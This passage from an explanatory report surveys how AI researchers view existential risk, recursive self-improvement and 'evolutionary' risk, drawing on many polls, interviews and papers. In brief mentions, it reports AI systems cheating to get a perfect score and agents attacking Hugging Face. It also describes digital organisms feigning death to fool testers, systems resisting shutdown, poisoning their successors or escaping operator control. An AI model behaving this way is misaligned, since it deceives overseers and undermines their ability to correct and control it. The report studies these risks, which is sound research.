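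The argument about self-selection is harder to settle. People who worry about extinction may be keener to answer a survey about it. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and sending many reminders. It also looked separately at respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median answer was also 5%, so people already interested in the topic cannot have produced the result on their own.

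The same check shows that respondents may have given their answers little thought. The lowest option on the scale was for people who couldn't remember thinking about the subject. Someone who has never considered a question can still give a number when a survey requires one. If such a researcher gives extinction a 5% chance, her answer is weak evidence that she recognises existential risk, let alone the evolutionary kind.

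People who dislike such surveys may also stay away, as Dietterich did. AI Impacts suggests, from a very small informal poll, that about a tenth of those who didn't reply, or about 8.5% of everyone invited, might have had reasons of this sort. If they would all have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents think like the people who did reply, the median for everyone invited would be at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers. AI Impacts reports that the answer at that point was still 5%, so refusals on this scale would not have changed the median. But the calculation depends on the views of the other non-respondents, who are about three quarters of everyone invited, and nobody knows what those views are.

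Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract more junior people. She also criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might care more about present harms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. It isn't clear whether that would raise or lower the extinction figure, since someone who expects AI to become very powerful might expect both greater benefits and greater dangers.

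Finally, critics point out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. AI Impacts replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any funder, and that it spends much of the money on paying respondents, which reduces bias. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, has also written an article setting out arguments against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct. None of this suggests that the funders influenced the answers, but they may well have influenced the choice of subject, so it is worth comparing the results with those of a survey by people who have different concerns.

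### The same tests for the UCL survey

AI Impacts has criticised the UCL survey in turn, mainly for its response rate, which it puts at 4%. The UCL team gives 7.6%. Both figures are correct, but the 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey, while the 4% includes only the people whose answers the team analysed.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
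| Started the survey | 15% | 7.6% |
| Reached the end | 14% | 5.3% |
| Number of respondents analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Payment | $50 | None |

On a like-for-like comparison, AI Impacts got roughly two to three times the UCL team's response rate. AI Impacts also complained that the team had excluded a fifth of the completed surveys and had not explained clearly how it chose whom to invite. The team answers much of this in its paper, where it lists the arXiv categories and dates it used and says it kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form.

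O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their respondents selected themselves to some degree. This probably doesn't change the finding that only a small minority of researchers worry most about existential risk. If those researchers were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share would be about 1.7%, and if they were half as likely, it would be about 6.6%. The finding would be badly wrong only if they had avoided the survey in very large numbers, and it's hard to see why they would have.

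The wording of the question favours familiar worries. Someone who can name only one thing will probably name something she has seen or read about recently, and in the summer of 2024 few people had seen an AI system modify itself. Sorting the answers also required judgement. Karanam notes that respondents often mentioned misuse without saying who would misuse AI or for what, so the misuse category could include anything from cheating in exams to engineering a pandemic.

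Both the UCL team and AI Impacts have a point of view. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Karanam says the language of existential risk grew out of "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology". The UCL team asked about respondents' single greatest worry, which makes any one risk look unimportant when worries vary this much. AI Impacts asked about probability, which lets every respondent express some concern about extinction.

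The UCL team also infers from researchers' priorities that they tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. But in the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. Many researchers apparently expect AI to become far more capable and still worry most about how people will use it.

### Doubts about AGI

The UCL respondents who didn't think AGI was inevitable were less concerned about the risks most closely related to the evolution of self-modifying AI. About 1% of them named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable. They were more likely to name hype (10% compared with 2%).

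O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a 2025 survey of 475 AAAI members that found similar doubts. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than pursue AGI directly.

This fits the suggestion from Szathmáry's institute that a focus on AGI draws attention away from evolutionary risk. A researcher who believes that only AGI could threaten humanity, and that AGI is far off, has little reason to think about what simpler systems might do once they can copy themselves. The surveys show that doubts about AGI and a lack of concern about existential risk tend to go together, but not that many researchers reason this way.

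### Mixed feelings

Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8%, and grouped them by how much risk and how much benefit they saw in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the largest group, at 40.9%, was ambivalent, meaning that its members saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% were positive, 9.5% were sceptical, and most of the rest had no clear pattern. Among the public, 21.2% were ambivalent and 4.4% were positive.

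The size of the ambivalent group helps explain the 87% in the UCL survey. A researcher can think that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks and still consider the risks very large, just as a surgeon may recommend an operation that sometimes kills. The researcher's answer to a question about whether the benefits outweigh the risks would not show how large they think the risks are.

Between August and October 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. The results, published in 2025, showed that the experts were more optimistic about AI than the public was, but that both groups wanted more regulation.

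The newest figures, from October 2026, come from a poll of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews, described in Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. Just under half (48.5%) expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good or very good, while 29.1% expected it to be bad. Most saw the main risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, much as the UCL respondents had two years earlier. With only 103 respondents, these percentages could easily be off by ten points, even if the sample was representative.

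### Specialists and lab staff

People who work on existential risk give much higher probabilities than AI researchers in general. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in that field, asked those due to attend for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

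When asked where their field should direct more of its resources, 73% of these specialists wanted more spent on the danger that people will use AI to seize power. On average, they favoured spending slightly less on preventing a takeover by AI itself. This doesn't mean that they consider such a takeover unlikely, since they may have thought that the problem already gets its share of the money.

Their median is five times the one AI Impacts found in 2023 and two and a half times the one from its fourth survey. Specialists may know more about the subject, but people also choose to specialise in existential risk because they already think it is high. Audiences can select themselves in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the organisers of an event on the subject at Harvard asked people a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before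 it began, and the mean answer was 50.5%.

It is harder to say how worried staff at frontier labs are. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI's own developers sincerely think it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports his warning and quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic and puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Later that month the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading labs. According to Smartmania, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more.

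The median answer in the AI Impacts surveys was also 10% in December 2024, although Hubinger's figure covers only ten years and refers only to extinction. Coxon's claim about "the people building AI" goes beyond the evidence. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented among them. No one has yet polled a representative sample of the lab employees who build the models and decide how freely anyone can copy them, so they may be more or less worried than the researchers in the large surveys.

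## What do researchers think about AI that improves itself?

Several teams have asked AI researchers about recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion, and the answers are the closest evidence there is on how researchers see evolutionary risk. A researcher who expects AI to design its successors with little human help accepts one part of the evolutionary argument, that new variants could arise without people making them, but may never have thought about the rest. An intelligence explosion could happen inside a single company that develops one line of models and approves every copy, and selection would have very little to act on.

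Doubts about self-improving AI are just as hard to interpret, because selection can act even on systems that have stopped improving. The answers therefore show how seriously researchers take AI that changes itself and which of its dangers they think of, but not how many expect selection to favour harmful systems.

### Scepticism in 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the AAAI, set up a panel of leading AI researchers to consider where their field might lead in the long term. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Thomas Dietterich, who later refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey. After months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975.

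In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. One of the panel's three subgroups, which reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, suggested that researchers should tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable about them. But some panellists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and distinguish its possible forms, and the panel favoured more work on how to verify what complex systems will do.

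Horvitz and Selman wrote this summary and did not report how many panel members held each view. It also reflects the AI of its time, since they mention that researchers themselves found the field's progress somewhat disappointing. About five years later, in his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. He thought a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds since then, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

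Many academics remained wary. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Vincent Conitzer (2026), an academic AI researcher and game theorist, recalls another event at Asilomar, in 2017, where a woman he had just met asked him when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. He was taken aback, and says that the other academics there also avoided such speculation. He now writes about the subject. As a simple test, he asked a commercial AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The resulting model was poor because the system had little computing power, but the system did the whole job from one short request, then tried out improvements when he asked.

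### An even split

AI Impacts has asked researchers how likely they think it is that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. In its version of the argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress will speed up, including progress in AI. This feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

AI Impacts reports that 299 people answered this question in 2023. 9% chose "quite likely" (a probability of 81–100%), 20% "likely" (61–80%), 24% "about even chance" (41–60%), 24% "unlikely" (21–40%) and 23% "quite unlikely" (0–20%). In total, 53% gave the argument at least about an even chance, and 71% gave it about an even chance or less.

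The table compares these results with those of earlier surveys. It also includes the researchers' forecasts for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, taken from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Gave the explosion argument at least about an even chance | Year by which such machines had a 50% chance of existing |
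|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 51% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 54% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 53% | 2047 |
| 2024 | Press coverage gives no figure | 2042 |

With 299 respondents, the 2023 figure could be off by about six percentage points through chance, so the first three surveys show no real change. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for highly capable machines moved 12 years earlier, but researchers apparently did not become more convinced that progress would then explode.

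AI Impacts explained the argument in the question, so these answers show what researchers find plausible, not what they already knew. The same approach would suit evolutionary risk. Surveyors could set out Hendrycks's reasoning in three sentences and ask how likely it is to be broadly correct, but they would need a separate question to find out who had come across it before.

The surveys also provide little information about what the people closest to self-improving AI think. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably under-represents staff at frontier labs, because these labs publish less and less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find respondents.

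### Twenty-five interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 AI researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026), and 25 agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each.

The team found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops at two large machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations and through contacts from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, which trains people in AI safety research and funded the study. The team looked for critics as well as believers. Still, nearly everyone it approached had worked on the subject or knew someone who thought they had something to say about it, so the percentages don't represent AI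 researchers in general.

Severin Field conducted the interviews and sorted the themes in the transcripts alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. For the charts, the team gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, one transcript at a time and had it assign each participant to a category.

Most participants expected AI to become very good at programming, then take over parts of research, and finally run whole research projects. They disagreed about whether existing trends would continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay on the same interviews, says that 12 of the 21 who addressed this question expected the trends to continue that far. Answers varied with where participants worked.

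| Affiliation | Number interviewed | View of the route to automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 7 | Mostly clear |
| Formerly at a frontier lab | 4 | Mixed |
| University | 9 | Divided, with several expecting major obstacles |
| Other companies | 3 | Mostly expected major obstacles |
| Non-profits | 2 | Mostly expected major obstacles |

Researchers at labs and universities also differ in how much they discuss the subject. All the participants at frontier labs said they and their colleagues regularly discussed recursive improvement, often with encouragement from their leaders. The academics had generally given it less thought. One doctoral student said, "I don't even think the majority of AI researchers even think about this problem". This is one person's view, but it is consistent with the low priority that the UCL team's respondents gave to existential risk. Participants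 attributed the difference mainly to who joins the labs, what they see there and what each side gains from believing in recursive improvement or doubting it.

Five of the nine academics were doctoral students and only three were professors, so even the contrast between labs and universities is based on a small number of people in each group.

### What the interviewees feared

The most common worry, raised in 18 of the 25 transcripts, was that automating AI research would amplify every other risk. One lab researcher called it "kind of like a superset worry", and another participant said that it "just speeds up other threat models". In 17 transcripts, people feared that AI would advance faster than institutions could understand or control it. People also mentioned the concentration of power (six transcripts), the loss of jobs or human relevance (six), and commercial pressure to use such systems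 before they are safe (three).

The questions may have encouraged the most common answer, which appeared in 18 transcripts. Field asked whether participants saw any risks arising from automated AI research, or ways it might significantly amplify other risks. A participant who simply agreed with the second suggestion would have given that answer. The fear that institutions will fall behind is better evidence in this respect, because none of the core questions suggested it so plainly. However, a description of a very rapid takeover by self-improving AI came up earlier in the interview.

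Both worries overlap with the evolutionary argument. Steels also worries about speed, and the three participants who mentioned commercial pressure came close to Hendrycks's point about competition. But a person can fear haste or competition without thinking that either would change which kinds of AI leave the most copies.

Doubts were nearly as common as worries. In 16 transcripts, participants questioned whether progress would become explosive, often because of technical limits. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas.

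Of the 25 participants, 18 expressed fear that self-improvement would amplify other risks and 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth, so at least nine expressed both. These views are compatible, since someone may think a runaway process unlikely yet worry about what AI would do to the world if its development went only three times as fast. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

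### Counts that disagree

The study's most quoted finding is that 20 of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The figure comes from the abstract, and Field repeats it in his essay. But Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, give the count as 14, which they read from one of the study's charts. Several other results also differ between parts of the paper.

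| Finding | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who see automated AI research as a serious or severe risk | 20 of 25, in the abstract | 14 of 25, as Bodkin and colleagues read the chart |
| Participants who expect labs to keep such AI for internal use | 17 of 25, in the abstract | Half of the 20 who gave a clear answer, in the main text |
| Participants who reject recursive improvement | Two, in the passage on risks | One, in the passage on technical limits |
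| Most frequent concerns | Concentration of power and secret progress, in the abstract | Amplified risks (18 transcripts) and slow institutions (17), in the main text |

Some of these differences may have innocent explanations. The 20 could come from Field's own reading of the transcripts and the 14 from Claude's classification. A participant could also accept the description "one of the most severe" risks but not "the primary driver" of risk. On internal use, the text describes six people who gave mixed answers, such as expecting companies to make different choices. Adding them to the ten who clearly expected internal use gives 16, one short of 17.

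The paper doesn't reconcile the counts, so the safest reading is that between 14 and 20 of the 25 people interviewed (56% to 80%) thought the risk serious. That is a majority either way, but the group was chosen for its interest in the topic, so neither percentage can be generalised beyond it.

The disagreement about internal use affects what the study implies about evolution. A lab that keeps its research AI to itself controls the copying, as a breeder does, at least until something escapes. If it publishes the weights, it gives up that control. Participants who expected internal use mostly mentioned competitive advantage (12 transcripts) and scarce computing power (10). Those who expected public release mentioned the need for revenue (10). Together, these reasons could determine how much AI reproduces, although none of them is about preventing reproduction.

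Field and colleagues also describe two smaller sets of interviews. Owen interviewed eight researchers for the research organisation Epoch AI in 2024, mostly about the tasks that make up AI research and when AI might take them over. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked five researchers to imagine that AI research had become fully automated, and focused on what would then slow it down. Neither project was designed to study risk, and 13 interviewees add little to what we know about how common any opinion is.

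### The letter from the labs

The interviews took place almost a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the public statements of 2026 are more urgent than most of what the participants told Field. Field reports that by 11 August 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that their companies "could be close to automating AI research" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

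The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines. Anthropic and OpenAI also formally endorsed the letter, so their employees had little reason to fear that signing would put their jobs at risk, and may have felt that they should sign.

We don't have a reliable figure for how many people these companies employ, so we can't say what share of them signed. The signatories would be about 12% of a combined workforce of 10,000, or about 4% of 30,000. Even an exact percentage wouldn't be the share of researchers who are worried, because some signatories may work in law or sales, and some worried researchers may not have signed. A person could also sign because they want the option of slowing down later, without thinking that a catastrophe is likely.

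Some leading researchers have personally gone further. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he fears a rapid cycle of self-improvement and expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment becomes more robust. Geoffrey Irving thinks the labs exaggerate how much they depend on coordination. Smartmania reports him saying that they could simply stop, whatever their rivals do.

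### The September paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest statement of the concern. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning; Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI; Jack Clark of Anthropic; and Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith, who both sat on the sceptical panel of 2009. They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that packs years of advances into months or less, and say that preliminary evidence suggests it could happen.

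Their argument depends on whether better AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. Economists express this as the returns to research effort, r. Progress fades if r is below 1, continues at a steady rate if r equals 1, and accelerates for as long as r is above 1. In a simple version of the model, in which the automated workforce grows in step with the quality of the software, the time needed for each doubling of software efficiency is the time needed for the previous doubling multiplied by

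2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, the tenth would take two weeks, and all ten would take about a year and a half. If r is 0.75, each doubling takes about 26% longer than the one before, and the tenth would take 32 months if the first again takes four.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but they admit that the data are limited. They also say that several things could slow the process down even if r is above 1. For example, experiments might need more and more computing power, or training runs might still take three months however clever the researchers are. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, and they accept that the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough to start an explosion.

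This calculation would work the same way if only one kind of AI system existed at any time, in which case there could be no selection between systems. A researcher could therefore accept the paper's main argument without holding any view on evolutionary risk.

Individual forecasts vary much more than the joint paper suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two of them. In August 2025, experts and skilled forecasters gave an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These are forecasts of different events, so the gap between them does not simply reflect disagreement. An AI could build a slightly better successor without tripling the growth rate of effective compute.

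### Dissent

The best-known critic of the idea of an intelligence explosion is probably François Chollet, an AI researcher who argued in 2017 that constraints and diminishing returns would prevent one. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) accepts that a newer system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, can propose and test changes to itself, including changes that make it better at making further changes. But the essay denies that such results alone demonstrate "a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence".

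The objection is correct, since the language model inside the agents never changed. But it is much weaker against evolutionary risk, which doesn't require acceleration or general intelligence, as the agent that got a perfect score by cheating shows.

Conitzer objects that people don't know what they are predicting. In October 2026 he attended an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, where his group had to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. One person refused to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from better cybersecurity to a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with human interests.

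Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so widely because people had different futures in mind. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI that still worked mainly on computers, some imagined AI that ran factories and built robots, and others imagined AI whose reasoning humans could no longer follow. The group also had to ask whether the process counted as recursive self-improvement if people still did some of the work. If so, he notes, recursive self-improvement seemed to have begun already.

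### A poll in October 2026

This ambiguity may explain a surprising result in an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers. Cybernews described recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. Playtech reports that 26.2% of respondents thought this capability already existed, and another 21.4% expected it within two years. 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and only 2.9% said it would never happen.

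Cybernews also asked how plausible it was that a system that can improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly two thirds of respondents found this at least somewhat plausible (30.4% very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible), while 7.8% said it was not plausible at all.

Asked about the main danger of the next ten years, however, 37.9% chose malicious use, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* also reports that 28.2% chose structural effects, such as economic upheaval or the concentration of power in a few companies, and that fewer chose AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The UCL and AI Impacts surveys together suggested that researchers can find a danger plausible and still rank others above it, but here a single group gave both kinds of answer.

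The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%. Others called it low, and a third group said too little is known to estimate it. The poll came a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put self-improving AI in the news, which may have made the danger seem more plausible.

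### Copying without selection

None of the surveys mentions natural selection, but researchers have sometimes discussed one of the conditions it requires. In 2009 the AAAI panel considered whether criminals or hostile governments might build viruses and worms that could learn and reason. Such programs would copy themselves, but the panel treated them as weapons that people would aim rather than as populations that might change on their own.

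Field's interviews came closest to the subject in an optional question about an international treaty under which AI systems could not "copy or improve themselves autonomously". In a similar statement in 2024, scientists meeting at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for AI not to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Such a rule would keep AI in a breeder scenario, since a person would have to approve every copy.

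The question combines two proposals, a ban on autonomous copying and a ban on autonomous improvement. A researcher might support the first, as Boudry would, but oppose the second because it would hold back useful research. If she called the treaty a bad idea, we wouldn't know which part she objected to. Field and colleagues report that participants were split on "red lines" in general, but give no separate count for copying. Critics of red lines mostly worried that nobody could define or verify them. One participant pointed out that even a compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code for a machine, might count as AI that improves AI.

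Human approval is also worth less if the humans don't understand what they are approving. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more, and they want auditors to question developers about the AI work they have accepted. Müller and his co-authors have a related worry about breeders who judge AI only by its behaviour, but Bodkin and colleagues reached theirs by thinking about code review, not evolution.

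Chan and colleagues discuss several of the ingredients of evolution. They estimate that one leading developer could already run enough copies of an expert-level AI to equal millions of top researchers. They warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors, which would be a kind of inheritance. They also fear that systems outside their operators' control could form lasting networks that act against human interests. If those networks made varied copies of themselves and the most persistent copies multiplied, the result would be Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's ecosystem scenario, but the main text of the paper does not discuss this possibility.

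Its authors may still have thought of it. One of them, Jeff Clune, also co-wrote *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which describes digital organisms that evolved to look dead whenever Charles Ofria tested them. So Clune knows that selection can reward software for deceiving its testers, whether or not he considers it a major danger from self-improving AI.

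## Do researchers who know the arguments worry more?

No known study has tested whether AI researchers worry more about evolutionary risk once they know the argument for it, although people who complain that researchers overlook this risk usually assume they would. Several studies have looked at older arguments about AI risk, either by comparing researchers who know the arguments with those who don't, or by explaining the arguments to researchers and recording their responses.

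Instrumental convergence is the older argument closest to the evolutionary one. Both predict AI systems that resist being switched off. In instrumental convergence, a system resists because staying on helps it reach its goal, whereas in the evolutionary argument, resistant systems become common because they leave more copies.

### Who had heard of instrumental convergence

Severin Field, who conducted the 2025 interviews on automated AI research, also surveyed experts on what they know about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports answers from 111 people, about 10% of the 1,090 he emailed. Most of those he emailed had published at NeurIPS. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge that supported the project.

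Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% worked on AI safety. These percentages fit a group of 86 people but not the full 111 respondents, so about 25 apparently skipped the question about their jobs, and the safety group probably had only eight members.

Field asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety: instrumental convergence, the alignment problem (how to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests), scalable oversight (how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors) and coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed).

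| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew a little (the remainder) | Knew it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Of the experts, 21% said they knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well, and at least 37% knew something about it. The abstract wrongly says that only 21% "had heard of" it, and this is the figure people are most likely to repeat. Field's table combines people who had never heard the term with people who had heard it but knew nothing more, so we can't tell how many had never heard it.

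Some of the unfamiliarity with instrumental convergence may also reflect ordinary specialisation, since machine learning is a broad field. In the same survey, 43% of researchers had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of how machines learn from data. The share was larger for instrumental convergence.

Researchers can have an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Similarly, a researcher who has never heard of "evolvable AI" could easily still expect the programs that are hardest to delete to be the ones that remain.

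### Concern as a duty

In the body of the paper, 77% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the abstract gives 78%). In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements, since 77% and 43% add up to 120%.

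Their answers may be consistent, since someone can think that engineers should be concerned about bridges collapsing and also that newspapers exaggerate how often it happens. But agreeing that researchers should be concerned is weak recognition of the risks, and 42% also agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

### Tools and agents

Field found that people who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own were more likely to think that we can always turn AI off and that the risks are overstated. People who expected AI to develop drives of its own were more likely to think that researchers should be concerned. He calls these outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

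Field describes the experts as clustering into these two viewpoints, but his evidence is a network of correlations between statements, some as weak as 0.25. Correlations that weak can appear even when people don't divide into two groups. He doesn't say how many people held each viewpoint, and many may have held a mixture.

Neither outlook corresponds to a view on evolution. Field's second outlook includes the belief that future AI will be more like a species than a tool, but the statements he tested were about what goes on inside a single system. Selection, however, can favour spam programs that filters miss even if none of the programs has any drives. So a researcher who correctly believes that every AI system is only a tool could still be wrong to conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

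### Why familiarity may not cause concern

People who knew more about AI safety worried more, though the link was weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Among those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those who knew instrumental convergence well, 29% thought future AI would be a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Only about 23 people knew instrumental convergence well, so this difference of 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

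Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about its dangers.

The safety researchers could also have produced most of the correlation by themselves. They know the terms because of their jobs, and they chose those jobs partly because they were worried. Suppose that familiarity makes no difference at all among everyone else. If a small group with share p differs from the rest on both measures, that alone creates a correlation of

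r = p(1 − p) × (difference in familiarity) × (difference in agreement) ÷ (product of the two standard deviations)

Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, about 1.7 points below everyone else's, and the standard deviation of all answers was 1.19. Field doesn't give numerical averages for familiarity with each concept. But if safety researchers averaged 3.5 out of 4 on instrumental convergence and everyone else averaged 1, with an overall standard deviation of 1.35, the correlation between familiarity and agreement would be about −0.22 even with no link within either group. That is almost exactly what Field found. The published correlation is therefore no evidence of a link among researchers outside safety, though this doesn't prove that there is none.

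Recruitment could have had a similar effect. Researchers who have read the arguments and rejected them may have little patience for another survey about them, just as Thomas Dietterich had little for the AI Impacts survey. If many of them ignored Field's email, the link between knowledge and worry would be stronger among those who responded than among AI researchers as a whole.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also found no link between reading and worry in an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Before hearing a talk on AI and extinction, people who had read a great deal about the subject estimated the risk no higher than people who had read little. Few in the audience were researchers, and nearly everyone was already worried, which would make a link harder to see.

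### What happened when people heard the arguments

Field's survey also included a small experiment, which is better evidence about cause and effect than the correlations. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read one of four texts chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. One text was by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook. Another was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The others were Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning mostly about other technologies, and a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

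Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field could not show that any of the texts had a real effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the results make it unlikely that a few minutes' reading greatly changes what experts think.

The talk at Harvard had a larger effect, at least on newcomers. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about the danger of superhuman AI, then answered objections from a moderator and questions from the audience. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Soares also co-wrote the study, which had no comparison group. People answered the second survey straight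 after the event, so the study could not measure how long the change lasted.

If researchers react as this audience did, explaining the evolutionary argument would probably affect mainly those who have never heard it.

### Ninety-seven interviews in 2022

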